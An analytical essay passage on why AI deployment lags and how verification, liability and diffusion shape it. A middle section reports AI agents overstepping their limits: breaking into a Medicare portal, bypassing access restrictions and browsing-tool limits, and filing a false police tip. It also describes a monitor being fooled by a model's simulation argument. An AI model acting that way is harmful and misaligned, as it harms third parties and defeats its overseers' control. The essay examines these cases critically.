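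MIT's NANDA initiative reported that 95% of company pilots with generative AI had no measurable effect on profit and loss, which has become the most famous figure on the subject. A pilot can save staff an hour a day without affecting the accounts, especially if they spend the hour on something else. Later reports also differ on the study's size. IntuitionLabs gives 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, while *The Deployment Wall* (2026) gives 150 interviews and about 350 survey responses. Both mention around 300 public projects.

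Data on what employees do may be more reliable than what executives remember. The monitoring company ActivTrak found that 57% of AI users spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In a separate analysis of more than 120,000 workers, 82% of AI users kept using it from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% used it enough to make it a consistent part of their work. Most users evidently find AI useful enough to keep, but not enough to reorganize their day around it. Weak tools could explain this pattern as well as unprepared companies could.

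*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on 16 interviews with engineers at 12 companies. At four of the companies, agents could do more in experiments than the company was willing to use in production. The engineers couldn't show in advance that the agents' work would be good enough, so people had to check it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), with 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that teams made agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than better algorithms. Both papers suggest that a team can either build checks around an unreliable agent or wait for a more capable one that needs fewer checks.

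The evidence in these studies also predates the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, and scores on business workflows have risen sharply since then. A company whose pilot failed in 2025 because the agent kept getting lost in the software might succeed if it repeated the pilot today.

### AI companies send engineers to their customers

AI companies have begun to copy Palantir by hiring forward deployed engineers. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, reports that postings for the job between January and August 2026 were up by more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025, compared with 13% for technology jobs in general. The median advertised salary was more than $188,000, about $43,000 above that of an ordinary software engineer. Paul Farnsworth, who runs a technology careers site, told Fore that companies struggle to connect powerful models to their own data,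 existing systems and ways of working.

OpenAI created a separate business for this in May 2026. The OpenAI Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion and agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which brought about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. OpenAI (2026) explains that these staff look for the places where AI would be most valuable, choose a few workflows with the customer, and connect the models to the customer's data, tools and controls. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that by July the company had agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would give it hundreds of such engineers.

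Anthropic set up a similar firm with three investment companies to serve mid-sized businesses, such as community banks and regional health systems. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) states that putting Claude into a company's core operations takes "hands-on engineering and deep familiarity with how each business runs". According to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026), four technology providers committed roughly $9 billion to such work between May and mid-July.

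AI companies spend billions on sending engineers to customers, which is good evidence that today's models need to be fitted to each organisation. The companies would like customers to believe that their products work out of the box, and would save a lot of money if they did. The engineers also do the kind of work that Constantin described, including sitting down with doctors and office staff to learn how they do their jobs.

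The evidence about AGI is much weaker. The engineers install today's models, which don't learn on the job as people do. If a future model could talk to the doctors itself and remember what they told it, it might do much of the engineers' work. The job postings are also a poor measure of how much work goes into fitting models to organisations. A rise of 1,000% is easy to reach from a low starting point, and LeadDev's *The rise of the forward-deployed engineer (FDE)* (2026) warns that the job title is spreading faster than any clear definition of it. Some of the new engineers may be consultants or salespeople with a new job title.

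AI companies also have commercial motives for placing engineers with customers. Engineers who spend months inside a bank learn what it will pay for, and once they have built its systems around one company's models, the bank will find it harder to change supplier. OpenAI might want this business even if its models needed very little adapting to each customer.

Neely (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*, describes two possible futures. In one, forward-deployed engineers solve the early problems of connecting AI to companies, and standard products then take over. In the other, every serious deployment continues to need these engineers, and AI becomes a service business with software at its centre.

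AI companies probably can't send engineers to most of their customers. If the OpenAI Deployment Company had 300 engineers working in teams of three, and each team spent six months with a customer, it could serve 200 customers a year. OpenAI says that more than a million businesses use its products, so reaching them all at that rate would take more than 5,000 years. Most of those businesses will either have to make do with simpler uses of AI or need a much cheaper way to adapt AI to their organisations.

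The number of engineers therefore matters less than how long each job takes them. If connecting a model to a hospital's records took six months in 2026 and takes two weeks with a later model, the later model will have replaced most of the work. If it still takes five months, four of them spent waiting for the hospital's departments to agree on who may see the records, the later model won't have helped much.

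## Permission, checking and responsibility

Even if the hospital's departments agree to let an AI see the records, someone still has to decide whether it may change a prescription or only suggest a change to a doctor. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, would call this a decision about the AI's power rather than its capability.

They think discussions of AGI often mix up the two. Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", for example, starts with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems. It also includes ordering materials and directing experiments, which a system can do only if someone gives it a budget and a laboratory.

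In their example of the medical researcher, the missing power is permission to experiment on patients. An AI working on a drug to prevent strokes could read everything published on the subject, choose the most promising compound, calculate how many patients the trial needs and write the plan. But finding out whether the drug works requires thousands of people to take either the drug or a placebo. An ethics committee and a regulator have to approve the trial, hospitals have to recruit the patients, and each patient has to consent. American drug trials also need a named investigator who takes responsibility for protecting the patients. A much more capable AI would write a better plan, but it would still need all these people to agree.

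Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor go a little too far when they conclude that no AI can do a medical researcher's job. An AI could plan a trial and analyse the results while a human investigator took responsibility for it. The AI would then do most of the researcher's work without having the researcher's power.

### Is a limit on power a failure?

Even a brilliant researcher can't give patients an untested drug without permission, and we don't consider this a failure of the researcher. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external" to them. On this view, society is working properly when an AI can't experiment on people without permission.

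Some limits are harder to defend. The company that won't let software release a payment may be protecting itself from fraud, or it may be following a rule that was written for hand-signed cheques and never reconsidered. If the rule costs more than it saves, the unpaid invoice is the company's failure rather than the agent's.

AGI would weaken the case for some limits on AI and leave the case for others unchanged, depending on what each rule is for. A hospital might require a radiologist to reread every scan because earlier software missed tumours. Once software misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, that reason disappears. The hospital asks for a patient's consent for a different reason, which better software doesn't affect. Many rules serve both kinds of purpose, since a person who has to sign a form may catch a mistake, and the signature also records who is responsible. Removing any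 of these limits would still require people to change the rule, and whether an AGI could persuade them to is a separate question.

### When delegation still pays

A company that gives an agent more power usually wants someone to check what it does. Checking costs money, and so do the mistakes it misses. We can write the cost of each invoice as

A + V + ecW + e(1 − c)L

Here A is the cost of the agent, V is the cost of a check, e is the agent's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the check catches. W is the cost of doing the invoice by hand, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. The first three terms follow *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), which adds up the costs of delegating, checking and redoing work.

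Say a clerk handles an invoice for $5 and gets one in 100 wrong, and each mistake costs the company $200. The agent charges 20 cents. A check catches 80% of its mistakes, and the clerk then redoes those invoices correctly. The cost per invoice is:

| | Agent wrong 5% of the time | Agent wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk does the work | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Agent, with a $2 check | $4.40 | $2.64 |
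| Agent, with a $4.50 check | $6.90 | $5.14 |
| Agent, no check | $10.20 | $2.20 |

The less accurate agent saves money only if someone checks its work, and it saves almost nothing if mistakes are so hard to spot that the checker has to reopen every document. With the more accurate agent, the company does best to skip the check. Better models can therefore remove the cost of checking as well as the mistakes, which is a good reason to expect a lot from AGI in routine work.

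The answer changes if a mistake costs $20,000, because the $2 check then reduces the expected cost of using the better agent from about $200 per invoice to about $42. The company also has to know the error rate before it stops checking. It would need to see about 300 invoices in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. An accounts department might check that many in a few weeks, but a firm that lets an AI choose its strategy may wait years to find out whether the choices were good.

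In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect this delay to matter more as AI improves. They argue that when machines can produce almost anything cheaply, economic growth will depend on how much of the output people can check. They point out that AI first became popular for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which a user can judge in seconds. Their argument is theoretical and may have a weakness, because the table suggests that people need to check less as error rates fall, provided they can measure those rates.

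The person who does the checking may also have different interests from the company. With the less accurate agent, the $2 check saves the company a net $5.80 per invoice. But if the clerk bears only a tenth of the loss from a mistake, perhaps as a bad performance review, the check spares the clerk about 80 cents of loss for $2 of effort, so a rational clerk would approve the invoice without checking it. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that a small difference in someone's skill at checking can change their best choice from careful checking to none. In their model, a better AI can leave an employer worse off, because some workers respond by checking too little.

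### What happened to code review

Programmers have already had to deal with large amounts of AI-written code. In most software teams, a second programmer reviews each proposed change before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human reviewers did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

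Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something like this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that if a person has to approve every action an AI takes, most of the benefit of automation disappears. The person then either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor.

But He and colleagues found that, with less human review, the company didn't have to undo or repair a larger share of changes than before. The AI reviewers may have done the job well enough, or some faults may still be unnoticed.

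Other studies differ on how bad the problem is. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, which is not an overwhelming amount of extra work per change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in public projects, the share of agents' changes that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for changes written by people. Teams can evidently adapt, at least in projects where anyone can see which changes went unreviewed.

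Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company this summer for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those asked how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. AI had taken over some of the easy checking and left people with the checking that depends on knowing what the team wants.

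Developers who used AI to review code did not find it easier to keep up. The most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try AI review, so this doesn't prove that it is useless. The developers found it more helpful when their organisation gave people time to review and made authors check their own changes first.

### Can AI check AI?

A second AI could do the checking, since it never gets tired and costs very little. For some work this is the only practical option. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, it searched about 481 million records of the model's activity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan picked out, which would have taken a person reading one a minute more than 75 working years.

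How well one AI can check another depends mainly on whether they make the same mistakes. An agent might get ten invoices in 1,000 wrong, and its checker might miss one mistake in ten. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the cause of the mistakes, one wrong invoice gets through. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both AIs share, the checker will miss all of those and one in ten of the rest, so five or six will get through. The company would still see the checker catching many mistakes and might conclude that it had solved the problem. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence.

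The checker therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent it is checking. For an invoice, that could be the bank's record or a call to the supplier. Anthropic saw why this matters when it tested its monitors on the earlier break-ins. In the most serious case, the model had argued that it was only in a simulation. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning accepted this argument and let the attack pass, but other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught it.

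Somebody also has to test the checker, for instance by adding invoices with known mistakes. The automated judge for freelance projects passed almost three times as many as human judges did, which came to light only because the two were compared. A low pass rate doesn't prove that a checker is good, either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that teams were slower to accept bot-written changes that GitHub's AI reviewer had examined, and less likely to accept them at all. The AI reviewer may have exposed real faults, or the bots may have written worse code in those changes.

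AI checking works best where a fixed procedure can determine whether the work is correct. A computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, whoever or whatever wrote it, though a person still has to check that the proof is of the right theorem. An AGI would presumably be a better checker than today's models in most fields. But if a company uses copies of the same AGI to do the work and to check it, the copies will share whatever blind spots the AGI still has.

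### Who answers for the mistake?

The law generally holds people and companies responsible for what their software does, because software can't own property or pay damages. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot on the airline's website that told Jake Moffatt he could buy a full-price ticket after his grandmother's death and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused the discount. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, as if the chatbot were responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

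The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but legislators have moved in the same direction. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that something else caused the harm or that others share the blame.

If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company can't make the agent repay the money. It may be able to recover some of it from the developer, depending on their contract and on what went wrong. More capability would make such mistakes rarer, and so cheaper for the company or an insurer to accept responsibility for, but somebody would still have to accept it. The company can retrain or replace the agent, but it can't discipline it as it could a careless clerk, who has a reputation and a salary to lose.

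Liability affects how much checking companies do. A company that pays for only a small part of the harm its agents cause has the same incentive to skip checks as the clerk who clicks "approve". Catalini and colleagues therefore want stricter liability and compulsory insurance. They expect AI companies to compete on their willingness to guarantee their agents' work. Such a guarantee would compensate a customer for a wrong payment, but compensation would do less for a patient who has taken the wrong drug.

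### Agents that got round the barriers

An agent that couldn't open another department's system used to stop, leaving an invoice unpaid. A more capable agent may find a way in and pay the invoice on time, but it would have entered the system without permission, which is a worse problem for the company than a late invoice.

A similar incident happened in Australia on 19 June 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

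People were slow to notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of agent runs, but didn't tell the Australian agency until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach happened. The agency's staff then took about a day and a half to spot the email. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response when the government revealed the breach.

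In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several milder cases, some on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, bypassed the limits on its own browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

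IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank. Police can accept anonymous tips partly because most people know that lying to the police can get them into serious trouble, but that threat does not deter a language model.

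These cases complicate the distinction between capability and power, because nobody decided to give the OpenAI agent access to the portal. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the flaw in the portal was part of the agent's surroundings and that people should have fixed it. That is true, but a flaw gives an agent power only if the agent can exploit it. More capable agents can exploit more of the flaws that already exist, so their power can grow without anyone granting it.

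### Bad judgement or missing barriers?

People who expect AGI to end today's failures can blame these incidents on bad judgement. A competent researcher who couldn't get the medical data would have asked for it or written the report without it, so the agent failed the new-employee test. There is also evidence that newer models behave better. Anthropic recreated one of its earlier break-ins as a test, and Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

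It is less clear that greater capability caused this improvement. Anthropic found that extra training aimed at good conduct reduced the biased reasoning behind some of the incidents, which suggests that developers have to work on conduct separately. If AGI is defined by what a system can do, we can't use the definition to predict what the system will do when a rule gets in its way. Even if we counted respect for rules as part of competence, so that AGI had it by definition, a company couldn't tell from a model's test scores that the model met that definition.

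The other explanation is that people hadn't set up the necessary rules and barriers. OpenAI's agent was running without the safeguards its public models usually have, and the portal had a flaw. In Anthropic's earlier incidents, a setup mistake connected Claude to the real internet during cybersecurity exercises, and nobody had told it which systems it was allowed to attack. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the exercises would have prevented these incidents. When Anthropic replayed one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. After Anthropic disclosed the first of these incidents in July, Fortune (2026) quoted Kok Tin Gan, head of the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, as saying that safety increasingly depends on what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval.

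Both explanations are partly right, but better judgement alone is unlikely to be enough for systems that run this often. If only one run in ten million went wrong, two billion runs would still produce 200 incidents. Employers don't rely on good judgement alone with people either. Many companies require two signatures for a large payment, even when they trust both signers.

The barriers can work without a person approving every step. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends giving an agent access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible where possible, and having the system shut down automatically when something looks wrong. An AGI could help build these barriers and look for flaws in a government portal before another agent found them. But it wouldn't settle how quickly a company must report a breach. The Australian government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law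 it hopes to introduce in 2027.

Barriers also have a downside. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites, but the company will now learn less from those evaluations about how Claude behaves on real websites.

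## Whether AGI could do the reorganising itself, and how fast

Many obstacles to using AI remain because there are too few people to clean the records, connect the software, build the safeguards and train the staff. An AGI could do much of this work, so it might remove the obstacles to its own use. Today's failures might then end within months of its arrival, but some could last for decades if the obstacles remain.

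### Why better models might not spread faster

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, however capable AI becomes. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train models; developers build products with it; people learn to use the products; and organisations and governments change their procedures and laws. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, explains that the early stages also depend on lessons from the later ones. For example, the developers of a medical tool may not know what to fix until hospitals have used it.

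A more capable model speeds up the first stage and probably the second. The last stage is the hardest to speed up because it often requires many people to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

They think this would remain true even if AI learned to improve its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI. They also told readers not to move towards their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, or away from it because of the next breakthrough. That advice is consistent with their view, but it means we can't use benchmark scores to test it and have to look at how quickly people put technologies to use.

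### How factories took up electricity

Electricity is the best-known example of slow diffusion. The economist Paul David made the comparison with computers famous in a 1990 essay. In 1900, two decades after Thomas Edison patented his light bulb, electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery in the United States. Electricity supplied just over 50% of manufacturing power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

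In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and belts, and used each motor to turn a section of shaft that drove a group of machines.

The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then put machines in the order the work moved, instead of wherever a shaft ran. New factories could have a single storey and lighter walls, because the building no longer had to hold up the shafts. Workers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the whole plant.

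For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Over the next ten years it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Electric motors had been around since long before then, so better motors can't explain most of the change.

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a company's 100 workers produce 100 units a month. It buys an AI system and has ten workers spend two years redesigning the business around it, so output falls to 90. When they finish, the same 100 workers produce 150 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises by two thirds two years after the purchase. In a later paper, David defended the parallel between electrification and computerisation against sceptics who thought the two had little in common.

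David and Wright attribute most of the delay to the poor return on replacing a factory that still worked, rather than to ignorance of the new methods. Suppose a new electric factory cost $10 million and saved $500,000 a year. An owner whose old factory was in good order would need 20 years to recover the money, so it made sense to wait until the old factory wore out. The owner would then have to build a new one anyway. If a steam-powered factory cost $9 million, the electric one would cost only $1 million more, and the savings would cover that in two years.

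This gives people who expect AGI to spread quickly a good reply. If the new factory saved $5 million a year, the owner would recover the full cost in two years and have little reason to wait. Electricity may have spread slowly partly because it saved too little at first, and an AGI that could do most of a company's work would save far more.

Two other changes helped electricity in the 1920s. The price of power had fallen, partly because political changes let electricity companies build large regional networks. The First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, after which wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices in about a decade. An AGI could have drawn up plans for the factories and the power network, but it couldn't have decided who would regulate the electricity companies.

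Telephone exchanges are a harder case for the optimists, because adoption was slow even though machines could replace the operators completely. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026) that telephone companies took from about 1920 to 1940 to automate operators' jobs, although the technology already existed. Unlike an automatic switchboard, however, an AGI might be able to plan its own installation.

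### AGI as its own consultant

*The real AI deploys itself*, an essay by the AI researcher David Scott Krueger, discusses that possibility. By "real AI" he means a system at least as good as the best human experts, a higher standard than matching a competent employee. He argues that human experts can already remove many of the obstacles to adoption, but are in short supply. With real AI, a company could have as many first-rate scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists as it had computers to run them.

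Krueger's argument is strong where skilled workers are scarce. OpenAI can't send human engineers to a million businesses, but it could send copies of an AGI. His essay lists four kinds of friction, and the extra labour would help with some much more than others.

The first is that AI may need to *learn from real-world experience*. Krueger replies that good scientists learn a lot from a few experiments because they think hard about which ones to run. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. An AI that learned as efficiently would need much less data than today's self-driving cars do.

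But learning to do something is different from proving that it is safe. A new driverless car would still need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. A company can speed this up with more cars, and a fleet as large as Waymo's would cover the distance in under three weeks. Adding patients doesn't speed up testing in the same way for a drug that might cause harm after five years of use, because giving a thousand patients the drug for a day each doesn't show what happens to one patient who takes it for years. An AGI could choose a better drug and design a better trial, but the trial would still last five years unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted the later harm.

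Extra labour would help most with *integration*, or fitting AI into a company's existing work. Krueger imagines AI companies offering free consultants and free one-month trials of an AI workforce. The AI would learn by watching employees and talking to them, as a new colleague does. It could document every procedure in the company and connect old software that no human engineer had time for.

Some of the reorganising would still depend on the business's own schedule. In a one-month trial, an accounts department closes its books once and may not reach the end of its financial year. The AI could study earlier years, but only from what people wrote down. Employees would also have to agree to share their data.

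Krueger expects an AI with great emotional intelligence to overcome managers' *lack of trust* by understanding and answering each manager's worries, and he expects competition to push the remaining managers to follow. However, an unusually persuasive AI could make managers more cautious, as it could when asking for data. A record of correct invoices is better evidence than a good conversation, but the company has to wait for the invoices to arrive. An AGI could make the wait easier by working alongside the clerk at first and showing where its answers differed from the clerk's.

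It is also uncertain how persuasive AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They made the same prediction about forecasting political events, but the best bots have already matched professional forecasters, at least on Metaculus's broader mix of questions. This suggests that they may have set the limit on AI too low, although a tie doesn't refute their prediction.

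The last friction is *regulation*. Much regulatory work is ordinary labour, such as preparing evidence, filling in applications and answering an agency's questions. AGI could do this quickly, and the agency could use AGI to read the applications. But someone with legal authority still has to give approval. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Tyler Cowen (2025) imagines AI producing ten times as many good drug ideas. Until the American drug regulator changes how it works, the number of approvals each year would limit progress more than the number of ideas.

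Krueger answers that AI companies could lobby against rules, find ways around them or even break them. Uber expanded illegally in many places, and by the time politicians reacted, its customers didn't want to lose the service. The comparison works best for services that people can start using on their own. Passengers needed only a phone to use Uber, but a patient who wants an unapproved drug usually needs a doctor to prescribe it and a pharmacy to supply it, and both could lose their licences for doing so.

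Opponents such as unions, rival companies or charities could also use AGI to look for safety problems, write objections and bring lawsuits. Krueger recognises that human labour can add friction as well as remove it, but he thinks AI companies would have the advantage because they would get the technology first. That advantage would shrink once they sold the technology to everyone.

The phrase "deploys itself" also makes deployment sound more automatic than Krueger thinks it is. He accepts that mistrust and regulation could slow AI down, and he wants society to decide on limits before such systems exist. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) objects to writers who treat AGI as an "alkahest", the alchemists' universal solvent, which would dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. The objection seems right about consent. When a patient refuses to join a trial or voters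 want a human judge, an AGI can't supply the missing consent by doing more work. It can try to change their minds, but they may still refuse.

### New companies and informal users

If an old company can't reorganise, a new one might replace it. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility, as a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies willing to ignore the rules could adopt AI early and out-compete the rest. A company founded after AGI could keep all its records in a form the AI could read, and it would have no middle managers guarding their data or procedures written for paper cheques.

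Factories in the 1920s offer some support for this, since owners got the most from electricity in newly built plants. New plants are expensive, but a company that sells only software or advice could start almost immediately. If 20 people and an AGI could offer the same accounting service as a firm of 500, the old firm might lose its customers before it had decided how to reorganise.

The new accounting firm would still depend on its customers. If a customer keeps its purchase orders in a system that outsiders can't open, the new firm would have the same problem as the invoice agent. A new bank needs a licence, and a new hospital needs buildings, doctors and patients who trust it. Bypassing old companies is therefore most promising where customers can switch easily and the new company can do the whole job itself.

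Employees can also go around their own organisations. The AI Futures Project says that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most cautious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's example was a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital has to buy, connect and approve a tool like that, but doctors started using ChatGPT on their own. The AI Futures Project cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

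This is good evidence that a general system spreads more easily than a specialised one, because each doctor can start using it without any installation. It is much weaker evidence that an AGI could take over the doctor's job in the same way. A doctor who types in a treatment plan and asks for possible problems supplies the context, checks the answer and remains responsible for the patient. An AI that prescribed drugs by itself would need the hospital's permission, which a doctor couldn't grant informally. The AI Futures Project also accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where companies would have to build robots and refit factories.

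### People as the part that doesn't fit

Companies today struggle to fit AI into work organised for people, and Patel expects this problem to reverse eventually. In the June 2026 episode, he suggested that advanced AIs may work in production systems organised for AI labour, where they think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people can't read. A company might then find people too slow and unreliable to include, even for work they could do well.

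Suppose a process has ten steps. An AI does nine of them in one minute each, and the other waits four hours for a person, so the whole process takes four hours and nine minutes. If the AI did that step too, also in one minute, the process would take ten minutes, making it about 25 times faster. Making the AI ten times faster while keeping the person would save only about eight minutes.

Cowen reaches the opposite conclusion from nearly the same idea. He thinks that once AI is very good, people will be the weakest part of any team, so much of the extra intelligence will be wasted and growth will stay modest. Patel thinks companies will have a reason to remove people. As with other limits on AI, who is right depends on whether the person is there only to catch mistakes or because the law or a customer requires it.

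Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, agreed with Patel and called the legal frictions "transitional". He argued that professional licences and the rule that judges must be human could disappear, because people have changed their political systems many times and more efficient ones tend to win. That may be true in the long run, but his examples range from hunter-gatherer bands to empires, a change that took thousands of years, so they don't show that a licensing rule would disappear within a decade of AGI. Imas pointed out that clients pay lawyers not only for legal skill but also to have somebody who stands behind the advice and whom they can hold to account.

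### Slow diffusion can still mean fast growth

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay, Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, shows that an economy could take decades to absorb AGI and still change extremely fast. He imagines 100 million AGIs that can do everything people can, including physical work through robots, and whose number doubles every year. Once investment in buildings and machines catches up, the economy's potential output also roughly doubles every year.

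He then assumes that diffusion is very slow, so that the economy takes 20 years to close half of any gap between actual and potential output. That is about 3.4% of the gap each year. If both start at 1, they grow like this:

| Years after AGI | Potential output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 68 |

After a year, people would barely notice a difference. After ten years, the economy would be using less than 7% of its potential, but it would be 68 times its original size. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most uses of AGI will take decades to arrive, daily life could change completely within ten years.

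The result depends on assuming that a larger gap produces faster progress. This is reasonable for work that AGIs can do themselves, since twice as many AGIs could connect twice as many companies' software. But it poorly describes work that has to wait in a queue. A regulator that can approve 50 drugs a year will approve 50 whether 500 or 5,000 are waiting, so output that depends on its approval grows by the same amount each year, however large the gap becomes.

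Cunningham expects that the incentive to get around such rules will become enormous. He also argues that if people are still a bottleneck, the machines aren't yet AGI. That follows from his definition only if people remain because machines can't do the work. The regulator might keep human reviewers because the law requires them, and they could still be a bottleneck even with AGI.

Cowen puts more weight on parts of the economy that change slowly, such as government and universities. As other goods become cheaper, these parts tend to make up a larger share of the economy. If half of all workers are in jobs that AI can't speed up, having AI do all the other work for free would at most double the number of people available for those jobs. Cowen guessed in 2025 that AI would add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. Over 30 years, that would make the economy only about 16% larger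 than it would otherwise be.

### Does slow adoption show that the models are weak?

Patel argues that none of these delays explains much about today. In December 2025, he said that if models could work like people, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He said AI companies' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of what it could be because the models were nowhere near as capable as those workers.

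The gap is now smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is a thousandth of the $50 trillion in annual wages that Patel has mentioned, and it leaves out every other AI company. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Patel's original revenue figure was rough, so comparing it with the $50 billion doesn't show that revenue grew tenfold in a year.

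Revenue and capability rose together, as Patel would expect. But customers also had another year to train staff and connect software, and AI companies hired engineers to help them. OpenAI's annualised revenue was also roughly flat in October and November, just after it released much better models. Two months is too short to prove much, but a long pause would count against the view that customers respond quickly to capability.

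Comparing revenue with wages also exaggerates how weak the models are, because AI is cheap. If a clerk handles an invoice for $5 and an agent does it for 20 cents, the agent's developer earns 4% of what the company used to pay the clerk. At that ratio, an AI that replaced every worker would bring in $2 trillion of the $50 trillion now paid in wages each year. That $2 trillion is only 40 times OpenAI's current revenue. Competition between AI companies could push prices even lower, so a very capable AI might earn surprisingly little.

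Adoption figures have a similar problem. *Lab vs. Life* cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. ActivTrak's more recent monitoring also found very light use. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a bad measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. An agent that finishes a day's work after one short instruction would hardly appear in such figures.

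Patel is probably right that weak models explain much of the low spending, since independent tests also show that models can't yet do most complete jobs. But we can't work out from total revenue how much of it is due to weak models. We can learn more by comparing organisations that have access to similar models but differ in how ready they are to use them.

### Inside the AI companies

AI companies are about as ready to adopt AI as any organisation can be. Their employees understand the models and want to use them. They don't have to buy the software or persuade a sceptical manager that AI is worth trying. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns about slow diffusion therefore hardly apply to them.

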